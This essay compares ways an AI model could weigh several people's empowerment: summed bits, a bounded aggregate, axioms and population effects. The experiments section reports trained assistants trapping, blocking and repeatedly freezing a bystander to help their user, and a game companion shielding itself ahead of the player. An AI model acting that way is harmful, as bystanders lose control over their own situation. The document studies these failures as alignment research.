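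Giving everyone equal throughput reduces the total even more, because a slow user then takes up most of the airtime. *Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks* describes how one slow device can slow everyone else on a Wi-Fi network, and argues that equal airtime protects users from each other's slow connections. With constant returns and ξ = 1, the bounded aggregate is closer to equal throughput, since it gives Ben 71% of the resource. But the paper's case for equal airtime relies on subscribers all paying the same fee. The case for equal resources is weaker if the people an assistant serves haven't each paid for an equal share.

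### Proportional fairness applied to people

An assistant could apply proportional fairness to people directly by maximising the product of their bits instead of the sum. A person with 0 bits then makes the whole product zero, so the assistant would never leave Ben with nothing if it could give both of them something. (This is not the product of option counts, which gives the same ranking as the sum of bits.)

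The product of bits also solves one of the measurement problems. If a modeller describes Ann's surroundings in enough detail to double all her scores, every product doubles too, and the ranking stays the same.

The drawback is that the ranking now depends on bits that Ann has under every plan. With 10 units and constant returns, maximizing the product of bits gives Ann and Ben 5 units each. If the modeller then discovers three light switches that Ann could already use, her 3 extra bits shift half a unit from her to Ben, even if the switches count only because of how the modeller described the situation.

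Heitzig and Potham's axioms also exclude the product, because a uniform delay can change how it ranks plans. A plan that gives Ann 10 bits and Ben 2 ranks above a plan that gives them 4 each, since 20 is more than 16. If a delay takes 1.5 bits from everyone, the products become 4.25 and 6.25, and the order reverses.

### Limited attention

A defender of the sum might say that these examples exaggerate because nobody can use a billion options. If people can attend to only so many, Ann's gains must eventually stop, and the assistant will then turn to Ben. This reply can hold for capability-based power but not for plain empowerment, which doesn't account for people's mistakes.

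Heitzig and Potham's best menu size, (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), comes from a model in which a person with k options picks the intended one with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person chooses. Ignoring discounting, the person's power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ p. A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and solving this for k gives the best size.

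So there is a cap, but it grows roughly exponentially with β. With ζ = 2 and menu sizes rounded to whole numbers, it looks like this:

| Reliability β | Best menu size | Chance of getting the intended option | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 4 | 54 | 51% | 3.80 |
| 5 | 147 | 50% | 5.22 |

Suppose β is 4 for Ann and 2 for Ben. Because their attention is limited, more options stop helping Ben once he has 6 and Ann once she has 54. If the assistant has 20 options to distribute, the sum is highest when Ann gets 15 and Ben gets 5.

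An equal split would leave both people with less power, so this division is not a fault of the sum. If they got 10 options each, Ann's power would fall from 3.25 to 2.88 bits, and Ben's would fall from 1.07 to 1.02 bits because having more options would lead him to make more mistakes. Even the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1 moves only one option from Ann to Ben, giving her 14 and him 6.

The cap applies only to a single menu. Power from independent choices adds up, so ten two-way choices give Ben 6.3 bits, almost six times what he can get from the best single menu. Unless making many choices tires them, returns are constant again, at 0.95 bits per choice for Ann and 0.63 for Ben. If the assistant can offer only ten such choices in total, the sum is highest when Ann gets all ten. A rich person can also get around the limit by hiring people to make choices for them, as in Heitzig and Potham's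 example of constant returns to money.

The cap can also change. Heitzig and Potham (2025) point out that β may depend on the circumstances, which gives the assistant a reason to seek conditions in which people choose more reliably. It might find them a quiet room, simplify a form, or teach them something. Suppose a lesson raises anybody's β by 1, and the assistant then adjusts their menu to the best size. Ann gains 1.43 bits and Ben gains 1.31. The lesson adds slightly more for the person who already chooses more reliably, so an assistant that maximises the sum would teach Ann rather than Ben.

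The difference is small enough that the order would reverse if the lesson raised Ben's β by a tenth more than it raised Ann's, which is plausible if beginners learn faster. Under the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1, teaching Ben raises the total about six times as much as teaching Ann, before the total is converted back into bits.

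## Whether one person's loss can be outweighed by another's gain

An assistant that only hands out new resources can leave everyone at least as well off as before, but many plans make some people worse off. Closing a street to cars, for example, gives pedestrians more places to go and drivers fewer. An assistant that maximises the sum of people's empowerment has to weigh the drivers' losses against the pedestrians' gains.

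Suppose Ann's only remaining choice is whether to stay in or go out, and a plan would lock her door. She would go from 2 options to 1 and lose 1 bit of empowerment. The same plan would double Carla's options from 1,024 to 2,048, raising her empowerment from 10 bits to 11, so the sum would stay the same. If Carla gained even one more option, an assistant maximizing the sum would lock Ann's door.

Adding up bits gives Ann no special protection, because a bit gained by Carla always makes up for a bit lost by Ann. Ann looks well protected when options are counted instead, since Carla needs 1,024 new options to make up for the one that Ann loses, and would need a million if she had started with a million. But in bits, Ann's last bit matters no more than the bit Carla would lose by dropping from 1,024 options to 512, even though Carla might not notice the difference and Ann would be a prisoner.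 People's bits also have no upper limit, so some gain elsewhere could always match any loss.

Many tiny gains can also outweigh Ann's loss. If a million people have a million options each, and a plan gives each of them one more, each gains about 0.0000014 bits. Together they gain 1.44 bits, which is more than Ann loses. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a similar case in 1998. An accident at a television station leaves a man in great pain, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the man should be rescued however many people were watching. Anyone who agrees with him will find it hard to accept summing empowerment across people.

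### A monster with a keyboard

It is easy to imagine a person with many thousands of times as many bits of empowerment as anyone else. Such a person is harder to dismiss as a fantasy than Nozick's utility monster, since, as Derek Parfit remarked in 1984, we can't really imagine a life millions of times as worth living as our own.

Suppose Max types 5 characters a second on a keyboard with 32 keys. If the description of the world records what he types, each keystroke is worth 5 bits, so he has 90,000 bits over an hour. The other people in the building have no keyboards, but each can choose one of eight rooms to spend the hour in, which is worth 3 bits. An assistant maximizing the sum would lock 29,999 of them into the rooms they were already in rather than unplug Max's keyboard, because together they would lose only 89,997 bits. Over two hours, Max's typing would outweigh the losses of twice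 as many people.

Max's lead would be much smaller if the world were described more coarsely or if the list of goals included only a few texts.

Capping how much each person can add to the total solves the problem more reliably. Under the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1, each person contributes between −1 and 0, so even if Max lost everything, the total would fall by less than 1. Locking in one person who had eight rooms lowers the total by 7/8, so two such losses outweigh his.

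### How delay invariance leaves three families

As explained earlier, Heitzig and Potham's axioms lead to a total of the form f(I₁) + f(I₂) + …, and delay invariance leaves only three kinds of f. The reason only three remain is fairly simple if f is smooth.

Suppose Ann has 1 bit and Ben has 5. The ratio of f's slopes at 1 and 5 determines how much Ben must gain to make up for a small loss to Ann. Suppose a uniform delay then takes 1 bit from each of them, leaving 0 and 4. If the delay must not change any ranking, the ratio of slopes must stay the same, so it can depend only on the gap between Ann and Ben, which is 4 bits in both cases. Each additional bit must therefore multiply the slope of f by the same factor.

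If that factor is above 1, f is a growing exponential, and extra bits matter more for people who already have many. If it is 1, f is a straight line, which gives the plain sum. If it is below 1, f is a negative exponential. When ξ = 1 and Ben has 4 bits more than Ann, a small gain for Ben is worth 16 times as much as the same gain for Ann in the first case, the same amount in the second, and a sixteenth as much in the third.

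For small changes, the sum and the third family don't differ much. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated how many options one person would have to gain to compensate for another person losing one of k options, when k is large. Under the third family with ξ = 1, someone who already has k options would have to gain two, and someone who has 2k would have to gain five. Under the plain sum, the numbers are two and three.

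### The axioms that exclude the sum

Three further axioms each rule out the sum. The first is disempowerment focus, which requires that adding an all-powerful person, whose bits tend to infinity, leaves the score unchanged. Under the sum, this person would swamp everyone else. The axiom therefore forces f to level off at a ceiling, which a straight line and a growing exponential never do. (How the score should respond to additional people in general is a separate question.)

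The second is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which requires the score to improve when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. If Ben has 5 bits and Ann has 1, moving one bit to Ann leaves the sum at 6, so the sum violates the principle. It would satisfy a weaker version that only required the score not to fall.

The sum even satisfies the strict version if the assistant moves options instead of bits. Taking one of Ben's 32 options and giving Ann a third raises the product of their options from 64 to 93, which raises the sum of their bits. Moving a bit takes 16 options from Ben and gives Ann only 2, so an advocate of the sum could reasonably say that being indifferent to such a transfer is already quite generous to Ann.

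Under the third axiom, limited trade-off, some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Summing violates this axiom because a gain of the same size always makes up for a loss. Only a function with an upper limit can satisfy the axiom, so this axiom also leaves only the negative exponential.

Heitzig and Potham's theorem, as they state it, requires either Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off in addition to the earlier axioms. But one of those earlier axioms, disempowerment focus, is enough to exclude the other two families. Someone who wants to keep the sum must therefore reject disempowerment focus, even if they have good answers to Pigou–Dalton and limited trade-off.

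The rest of the proof fixes the details of the formula. A negative exponential has the form −2^(−ξI), possibly multiplied by a positive number and with a constant added. Since a person with infinite power must contribute nothing, the constant is zero. A final axiom says that when a single person plays two unrelated games, the scores of the games must add. The person's bits add, so the exponentials multiply, and a logarithm is needed to turn the product back into a sum. This gives the bounded aggregate:

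P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

For one person, P equals ξ times I, so it matches that person's bits only when ξ = 1.

### How strongly the last bit is protected

Heitzig and Potham derive a corollary about people who each have a single two-way choice. If one person loses that choice, no gains to k others can make up for it as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one other person when ξ = 1 and seven when ξ = 3.

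The table shows how many options each of the others would need for the score to recover after Ann loses her last choice between two options. Fractions are effective numbers of options, which can occur when outcomes are uncertain.

| Who gains | Plain sum | Bounded aggregate, ξ = 1 | Bounded aggregate, ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person with 2 options | 4 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
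| 2 people with 2 options each | 2.8 | 4 | No number is enough |
| 8 people with 2 options each | 2.2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 person with 1,024 options | 2,048 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 1,000 people with 1,024 options each | 1,024.7 | 2,098 | No number is enough |

The protection is absolute against a small group, but small gains to each member of a large enough group can override it. With ξ = 1, one person with two options can't compensate for Ann's loss even by gaining a billion more, but two such people can by gaining three more each. Protecting her last choice against everyone else on Earth, if each of them also had two options, would require a ξ of about 33.

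The same arithmetic applies at every level of power, not just to a person's last bit, because the exchange rate depends only on the gaps between people. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 1,024 options and ξ = 1. If Ann drops to 512, nothing Ben could gain would make up for it, although neither of them is close to powerless. In general, if someone loses 1/ξ bits or more, no gain to one other person who started with the same power can compensate. A gain to someone with much less power easily could, since a person who goes from two options to three adds about 170 times as much to the total as Ann's loss takes away.

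### Minimal rights

Heitzig and Potham link this protection to minimal individual rights, citing a social choice paper, *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1996). Pattanaik and Suzumura model a structure of rights as a game form, which lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves. Such a right guarantees Ann a move, but the outcome can still depend on what others do.

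An earlier idea by Amartya Sen is closer to protecting one bit. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, explains Sen's libertarian claim, which lets each person's own preference decide between at least one pair of social states, whatever others think. A choice between two states is exactly 1 bit. The two states might differ only in whether Ann's bedroom is white or pink.

Unlike Sen's claim, which protects a person's choice about a particular matter, the bounded aggregate protects an amount of control. An assistant could lock Ann's front door and give her a lamp switch instead, and she would still have 1 bit. Under Sen's claim, her right to choose the colour of her bedroom also doesn't lapse when two other people would benefit from overriding it.

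Rights also usually distinguish between taking something away and failing to provide it. The bounded aggregate compares only the resulting states, so it doesn't make this distinction. If Ann's door is already locked and Ben has two options, an assistant using ξ = 1 would unlock her door rather than give Ben a billion more options. This helps Ann more than a right against being locked in would.

Sen also proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can both give people this kind of say and always follow what everybody prefers. A similar problem arises with bits, since Ann may want Ben to make her last choice for her. If he has one two-way choice of his own, the transfer would leave her with 0 bits and him with 2. An assistant that maximised the sum would be indifferent, but one that used the bounded aggregate would refuse, even if both of them wanted the transfer.

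### The defender's reply

Defenders of the sum can reply that the axioms against it assume what is in dispute. Under limited trade-off, some losses are beyond compensation. Disempowerment focus requires a ceiling on what each person can add, which means nearly the same thing. Heitzig and Potham are fairly open about this. They say they want strong inequality aversion because disempowerment is their main worry, and they concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, giving the corollary about the last bit as an example.

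Nozick objected to trading one person's loss for another's gain, arguing that no "social entity" receives both. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that such trades don't require one. It is enough to believe, as most people do, that benefiting ten people is better than benefiting one, and that a great benefit to one person is better than a slight benefit to another. This is a good answer to someone who rejects all trade-offs between people, but it doesn't show that one person's gain of a bit of empowerment always makes up for another's loss of a bit. The bounded aggregate also allows many people's gains to outweigh one person's loss.

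A designer could also reject the one-for-one rate without accepting a ceiling. Suppose the score is the sum of the square roots of people's bits. This satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, and a large enough gain can still outweigh any loss. If Ann loses her last bit, Carla has to go from 10 bits to about 17.3 to make up for it, or from 1,024 options to about 164,000. Under the sum, she would need only 2,048 options.

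Delay invariance rules this out. A plan that gives Ann 9 bits and Ben 1.1 has a higher total of square roots than one that gives them 4 bits each, but if a delay takes 1 bit from everyone, the order reverses. The axiom has some appeal for capability-based power, but a uniform delay doesn't generally take the same amount of channel capacity from everyone. A designer who uses ordinary empowerment therefore has less reason to accept delay invariance, and can be moderately averse to inequality while still allowing one person's gain to outweigh another's loss.

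Strong protection can also deny other people large gains. To preserve Ann's last two-way choice, an AI maximizing the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1 would forgo unlimited gains for 512 people who have 1,024 options each. With ξ = 3, it would forgo them for 939 million such people. That may be right if her choice is whether to leave the house, but it is absurd if her choice is whether a lamp is on, even though both choices are one bit.

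### Choosing drinks for two guests

One way to test these rules is to ask people what they would do. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked online participants in the United States to imagine that they managed a hotel and had to pick one drink to serve to two guests. Participants saw tables of how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, the first drink was worth 3 points to one guest and 4 to the other, the second 5 and 8, the third 4 and 11, and the fourth 12 and 2. The third drink has the highest total, but the second is best for the worse-off guest.

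Each version had 33 to 36 participants, and each participant made 20 such choices. Different rules often lead to the same choice of drink, so Gates and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much weight each person gave to four aims: the highest total, the best result for the worse-off guest, the best result for the better-off guest, and a small gap between the two.

| Version of the task | Best described by helping the worse-off guest | Best described by maximising the total |
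|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 83% | 3% |
| Robot manager | 63% | 17% |
| Robot serving friends | 83% | 9% |
| Robot serving strangers | 71% | 6% |
| Participant is one of the guests, but doesn't know which | 48% | 18% |

In the last version, the choices of another 27% of participants best fit a rule of making the better-off guest as happy as possible. When Gates and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everybody in that version, the worse-off guest and the total got almost equal weight. Some participants described the choice as a gamble, whereas participants in the other versions more often used words like "fair". But a test across all five versions found no significant difference, so the shift towards the total is only suggestive.

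Other participants served the same guests two or three times. They seemed to keep a running tally and help whichever guest would otherwise have the lower total. Serving the third drink and then the fourth gives the guests 16 and 13 points, while serving the second drink twice gives them 10 and 16. Comparing totals means adding up each guest's points over time before comparing the guests, the reverse of the order Heitzig and Potham chose.

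The results count against the plain sum as a description of what people want from a helper, but they don't show that people give the worst-off person absolute priority. If one point of enjoyment counts as one bit, the bounded aggregate also picks the second drink whenever ξ is above about 0.32. The totals in the tables never exceeded 16 points, so participants never had to give up an enormous gain for one guest to spare the other a small loss. Gates and colleagues expect that everybody would choose 4 and 80 points over 4 and 4, but the worse-off guest gets 4 either way. Replacing 4 and 4 with 5 and 5 would be a better test of absolute priority.

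Earlier studies gave mixed results. According to Gates and colleagues, Yaari and Bar-Hillel found in 1984 that 82% of participants favoured the worse-off person when dividing fruit that people needed for their health. When the fruit was only a matter of taste, 28% did so and 35% maximised the total. If people judge options the same way, they may want an assistant to protect Ann's front door much more strongly than her lamp. The hotel study also involved only two guests, and points of enjoyment rather than control. Neither guest had a drink at the start, so participants never had to take anything from either of them.

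## Experiments with assistants that maximise a sum

Most of the arguments so far rely on calculations about a few imaginary people. Very few researchers have trained an assistant to maximise a sum of people's empowerment. The closest test is a small trial in an appendix to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a paper that Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first published as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The rest of the paper is about assistants that serve one person, which provide the comparison for the trial.

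### A user, a bystander and some boxes

Yang and colleagues built a collection of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. In the main experiment, each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each head for a goal square and can't walk through each other. Only the assistant can move the boxes. Each person earns a reward for reaching their own goal, whether or not the other succeeds.

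The assistant learns by trial and error over 1.25 million steps. Its reward at each step is an estimate of the user's empowerment three steps ahead, and it receives no information about where anyone wants to go. The bystander's empowerment isn't used in training. Yang and colleagues measure it afterwards, and they count the bystander as disempowered if it is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

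They also trained an assistant to help the user reach their goal, a method they call goal inference. According to the appendix, this assistant observes the user's goal, so it may have had little to infer. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Empowering the user | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
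| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without occupying a square | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are 5 percentage points or less. The two kinds of assistant don't differ significantly in the first two rows, but they clearly do in the last two.

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts in which the bystander lost the most. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it arranged the boxes into a narrow gap and waited there. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when they tried to move near the user.

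Freezing was a much bigger problem under goal inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowering assistant has less reason to freeze anyone because its estimate is already based on a bystander who moves at random. This puzzles me because someone who moves at random can still get in the user's way, so freezing them should raise the user's score. The explanation works if the simulated bystander keeps moving after the assistant has frozen the real one.

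The random baseline may also explain part of the low rate. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which makes it easier for the trained assistant to do better. The baseline also matters in the corner example, where the bystander lost nothing they had at the start, but a random assistant would probably have moved the box eventually.

The rates also depend on the program that generates the layouts. It starts the user in a spot with few open neighbours, puts boxes around the user, and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore usually needs help, and the bystander usually has something to lose. We can conclude that this kind of harm is easy to produce, but we can't infer how often it would happen in a home or a hospital.

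The problem doesn't seem to depend on one particular score. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues reported it on example grids with four scores, including the variance measure from Du and colleagues and a count of the squares the user can reach.

They also prove a theorem about when the harm occurs. It concerns trade-offs, meaning actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained assistant makes η more trade-offs than the random one, with later choices discounted, and its other differences in behaviour raise the bystander's empowerment by at most ε, then the bystander ends up worse off whenever ηδ is greater than ε. For example, ten extra trade-offs (after discounting) that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.1 bits outweigh other gains of less than 1 bit. The theorem mostly just adds up losses and gains, and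 it doesn't predict which assistants will learn to make such trade-offs.

### What the estimate measures

The user's effective empowerment depends on how they behave, which the assistant doesn't know, so Yang and colleagues estimate it. Their program simulates many futures for each move the user could make. In each future, the user makes that move while everyone else moves at random, and then everyone, including the user, makes two more moves at random. The program records the square where the user ends up and calculates the mutual information between the user's first move and that square.

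The score measures how much the user's first move still affects where they end up after two more random moves. Suppose the user is alone at the centre of an empty 5 by 5 grid, can move in four directions, and stays put when something blocks the way. With three deliberate moves they could end on any of 16 squares, which is 4 bits of empowerment. The score is only 0.62 bits, because the random moves often undo the first one.

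Walls can raise the estimate. Walls that fill the four corners of the grid leave four corridors, each two squares long, that meet in the middle. The user can reach only 9 squares, so their empowerment falls to 3.2 bits. But the estimate rises to 0.94 bits, because someone who moves at random is more likely to stay in the corridor they first entered. An assistant that maximised this estimate would choose the corridors over the open grid. That might be one reason an assistant in the main experiment built a narrow gap, although Yang and colleagues don't suggest it.

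The first version of the paper calls the estimate a lower bound on effective empowerment. It is a lower bound on empowerment with everyone else moving at random, but effective empowerment can be lower than the estimate for people who behave predictably. The simulated people here are predictable because they follow a route-planning algorithm.

The estimate also counts only the person's own position. It doesn't include whether they are holding a key, for instance, even though the people in the next trial need one.

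### The trial of the sum

Yang and colleagues tested the summed objective in 110 layouts that differ in where the key and the goal are. A person must pick up the key before reaching the goal to get a reward. An assistant that empowered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96%), far more than the 27% to 56% in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The layouts may be variations on a few similar designs, in which case they count as fewer than 110 independent tests.

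Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose by about 0.78 standard deviations in 52% of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, this one also lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's, and both changes were significant. They don't report how large these changes were, so it isn't clear whether the two people gained or lost overall.

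They also don't explain how they sorted the layouts into the 52% and the 48%. If they sorted the layouts by result before testing each group, the first group's p-value (below 0.001) means little.

The direction of the change in empowerment is unsurprising, because perfect training would guarantee it. Suppose the assistant that serves only the user achieves long-run scores of 10 for the user and 4 for the bystander. No assistant can give the user more than 10, and one that maximises the sum must reach a total of at least 14, so the bystander must get at least 4. Because the total cannot fall, the bystander gains at least as much as the user loses.

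There is no such guarantee relative to the random baseline. Suppose the bystander would score 6 with a random assistant, and the trained assistant can give the user and bystander either 10 and 4 or 7 and 6.5. An assistant that maximises the sum chooses the first option because its total is 14 rather than 13.5. This leaves the bystander below 6, and therefore disempowered by Yang and colleagues' definition. Some of the 48% may be cases like this, in which the user gained more from blocking the bystander than the bystander lost, but imperfect training could also explain them.

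The results for reward are more informative, since empowerment and reward can move in different directions. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the user lost both empowerment and reward when the assistant maximised the sum, although both people still did significantly better than with a random assistant. A user who had bought the assistant might be dissatisfied with this result. Yang and colleagues suggest that accepting a lower reward for the user may fit society's values better, but they leave the question open. They also note that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when there are many.

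### Two people with the same abilities

The trial can't show whether maximising the sum concentrates control among a few people. The estimate measures the effect of a single move chosen from four, so neither person can score more than 2 bits, and even the four corridors give only 0.94 bits. Neither person can therefore gain as large a lead as the typist with the keyboard.

Both people also have the same moves, so the same help adds about the same number of bits to either person's empowerment when they are in the same position. The sum produced its worst results when people's return curves differed. An experimenter could test this by letting the bystander cross two squares at a time, or by making the user walk more slowly, and seeing whom the assistant helps.

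Scores this small make it hard to distinguish the sum from more egalitarian rules. Under the bounded aggregate with ξ = 1, a small gain for someone who is 0.94 bits behind counts 1.9 times as much as the same gain for the other person. If the gap were 10 bits, it would count 1,024 times as much. The sum and the bounded aggregate might well produce similar assistants on these grids, and very different ones in a world where some people can become far more empowered than others.

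The trial also can't show many tiny gains outweighing one person's large loss, because it has only two people. No one enters or leaves the grid, so the trial provides no evidence about how the sum behaves when the population changes.

### An earlier result under the same name

Yang and colleagues call their sum "joint empowerment" and credit the idea to a 2020 paper by van der Heiden and colleagues. But in that paper, the term means the capacity of everyone's combined actions, which generally differs from the sum.

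The 2020 paper sums a different quantity, "transfer empowerment", which measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action. With several agents, the paper adds up all the others' influence on one of them. None of the agents is an assistant or represents a person the others are meant to serve. They share a task, and van der Heiden and colleagues add one of the two measures to the task reward so that the agents learn to respond to each other.

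In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. With MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together, they collided in 53.3% of episodes and succeeded in 80.5%. Adding joint empowerment cut collisions to 13.3% and raised success to 95.9%, probably because agents that are close together have less room to manoeuvre. In a driving task with three cars, joint empowerment reduced collisions from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions, and from 31.9% to 12.4% on a road with obstacles.

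Van der Heiden and colleagues tested transfer empowerment in a task where one agent sends messages to guide another to a target. In an easy version, the agents reached the target about 92% of the time with or without transfer empowerment. In a harder version, with fewer symbols than landmarks and with obstacles that only the sender could see, transfer empowerment raised the success rate from 40.5% to 61.1%.

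Although the paper's tables give no margins of error, the improvements are large. They are evidence that joint empowerment helps a team with a shared goal, but they do not show that an assistant should add up the separate scores of people with different goals.

### A weighted sum for a game companion

The game companion from 2016 did combine separate scores. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had it accompany a player through a simple dungeon game. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of a weighted sum:

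0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.3 × the companion's influence on what the player perceives + 0.2 × the companion's own empowerment

They found these weights by trial and error, and describe the companion's behaviour in a few scenes. When an enemy is about to shoot the player, the companion kills the enemy if the player's empowerment has any weight, and otherwise ignores the threat. The second term keeps the companion near the player. A narrow corridor lowers the companion's own empowerment, so it follows the player through one only if the weight on influence is at least 0.3.

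In another scene, enemies threaten the player and the companion at once. If the player can survive a hit, the companion saves itself first and lets the player get hurt, then kills the player's attacker. If the hit would kill the player, the companion sacrifices itself. A bit of the player's empowerment counts 2.5 times as much as a bit of the companion's, so one would expect this sacrifice if both have similar scores. With equal weights, the companion would have no clear reason to put the player first.

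Unequal weights are much easier to justify here than between two people, since nobody minds if a game character loses control. The term for influence would also be risky in an assistant for people, because it would reward the assistant for being able to affect them.

Guckelsberger and colleagues found that the companion sometimes kept out of the player's line of fire, because its calculation treated the player as no less likely to shoot it than to do anything else. They fixed this by making the companion ignore player actions that would probably reduce its own empowerment to zero. An assistant that assumes everybody moves at random could make a similar mistake and protect one person from another who means no harm.

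### Tests still to come

Newer experiments don't seem to have filled the gap. The 2026 simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues involve one human and last a single step. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how trained agents affect their teammates' choices, but none of the agents tries to maximise a sum.

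In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper that would estimate their measures in larger worlds and test the approach empirically. It doesn't appear to have come out yet. They also call for independent experts to look for ways the whole approach could fail, and hope that it can eventually be studied with real people. The robot Heitzig and Potham trained in 2025 had only one simulated person to help, and with one person the bounded aggregate ranks states exactly as the sum does.

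## How the sum responds to the number of people

The number of people stayed fixed in each of these experiments. But an assistant that runs a hospital, allocates housing or advises a government will affect how many people there are, and every birth or death changes the number of terms in the sum.

Empowerment is never negative, because a person with no influence has 0 bits. So if one more person arrives and nobody else loses empowerment, the sum cannot fall, and it rises if the newcomer has any influence. Newcomers usually use up some resources, though, so the effect on the sum depends on how much there is to share.

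### A hundred units to share

Suppose a population shares 100 units of resources equally, and a person with m units has log₂(1 + m) bits of empowerment. Someone with nothing has one option, and each unit adds another. The table shows what happens as the population grows, first when survival uses no resources and then when each person uses 1 unit to survive.

| People | Bits each | Total bits | Bits each, with survival cost | Total bits, with survival cost |
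|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.66 | 6.7 | 6.64 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 34.6 | 3.32 | 33.2 |
| 37 | 1.89 | 69.9 | 1.43 | 53.1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 137.5 | Not enough to survive | Not enough to survive |

Without a survival cost, adding people keeps raising the total towards a limit of about 144 bits, while each person's share falls towards zero. Newcomers start with no units, and because returns diminish, moving units to them from people who have many raises the total. With 1,000 people, each has about as much control as they would get from a two-way button that gives the wrong result 29% of the time.

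This result depends on the return curve. With constant returns of one bit per unit, the total is 100 bits however many people share the resources. With the increasing curve m²/10, one person has 1,000 bits and a hundred people have 10 bits in total, so the sum is highest with a population of one.

With the survival cost, the total peaks at 37 people. Each has 2.7 units, of which one keeps them alive and the other 1.7 provide 1.43 bits. If the budget grows tenfold to 1,000 units, the peak moves to 368 people with 1.44 bits each, so there are about ten times as many people, each with hardly any more control. Thomas Malthus predicted something similar in 1798, when he argued that population growth would use up any gain in food, but an assistant maximising the sum would pursue this outcome deliberately.

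The level of empowerment per person that maximizes the total is higher when each person needs more resources to survive. If each person needs 10 units to stay alive, 100 units produce the highest total when 6 people share them, with 2.9 bits each.

### The parallel with the repugnant conclusion

In 1984 Derek Parfit described the "repugnant conclusion" that, however well ten billion people live, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were only just worth living. Ranking populations by total well-being implies this conclusion, and summing bits of empowerment implies a parallel one. Ten billion people with 100 bits each have a total of one trillion bits, and any population of more than 100 trillion people with 0.01 bits each has a higher total.

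We can reach the same conclusion without summing. Take ten people with 10 bits each, and add ten others with 2 bits each, leaving the first ten unaffected. It is hard to say that this makes things worse. Now give all twenty 7 bits instead. The average rises from 6 to 7 and the inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement. Twenty people with 7 bits each therefore rank above ten people with 10 bits each, and repeating the two steps ranks a vast population with hardly any control each above the original ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out this argument for well-being and notes that it assumes we can always compare two populations.

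According to *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson, 2022), the problem affects every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only total utilitarianism, so the sum of bits shares it with many other views.

The analogy fails in one important way, because a life with hardly any control needn't be a life barely worth living. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) repeats Parfit's picture of a life barely worth living, with an assembly line, potatoes and Muzak. Someone living that life might still have dozens of bits, while a contented monk might have very few. The conclusion about bits is therefore less repugnant, since the thousand people with 0.14 bits each could all be happy. But its best defence is also weaker. A total utilitarian can say that every extra life is good for the person who lives it, whereas the thousand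 people could just as well be miserable.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), twenty-nine philosophers and economists agreed that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the repugnant conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion or agree on why implying it isn't decisive, and some of their reasons apply better than others to a sum of empowerment in bits.

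Some of the signatories distrust our intuitions about enormous numbers of people. That doesn't help much here, because the example with 100 units needs only a thousand people. Some suspect that we fail to see that many small amounts of welfare can add up to something very valuable. This applies to bits only if a small amount of control is valuable to the person who has it. Others think that "a life worth living" may be too unclear for the conclusion to mean anything. Zero bits is well defined, though it may not mark anything important.

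A better defence is that the repugnant conclusion assumes a population that can grow without limit. Zuber and colleagues suggest that theories that imply it may agree with theories that avoid it in cases that could actually arise. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) also plays down its importance for policy, and the textbook chapter *Population Ethics* notes that the total view need not recommend the largest possible population in practice. The survival cost supports this defence, since it stops the sum from favouring a thousand people with almost nothing. Still, a population of 37 people with fewer than three options each could arise, and other rules would not agree on it, since the average, for example, is highest with one person.

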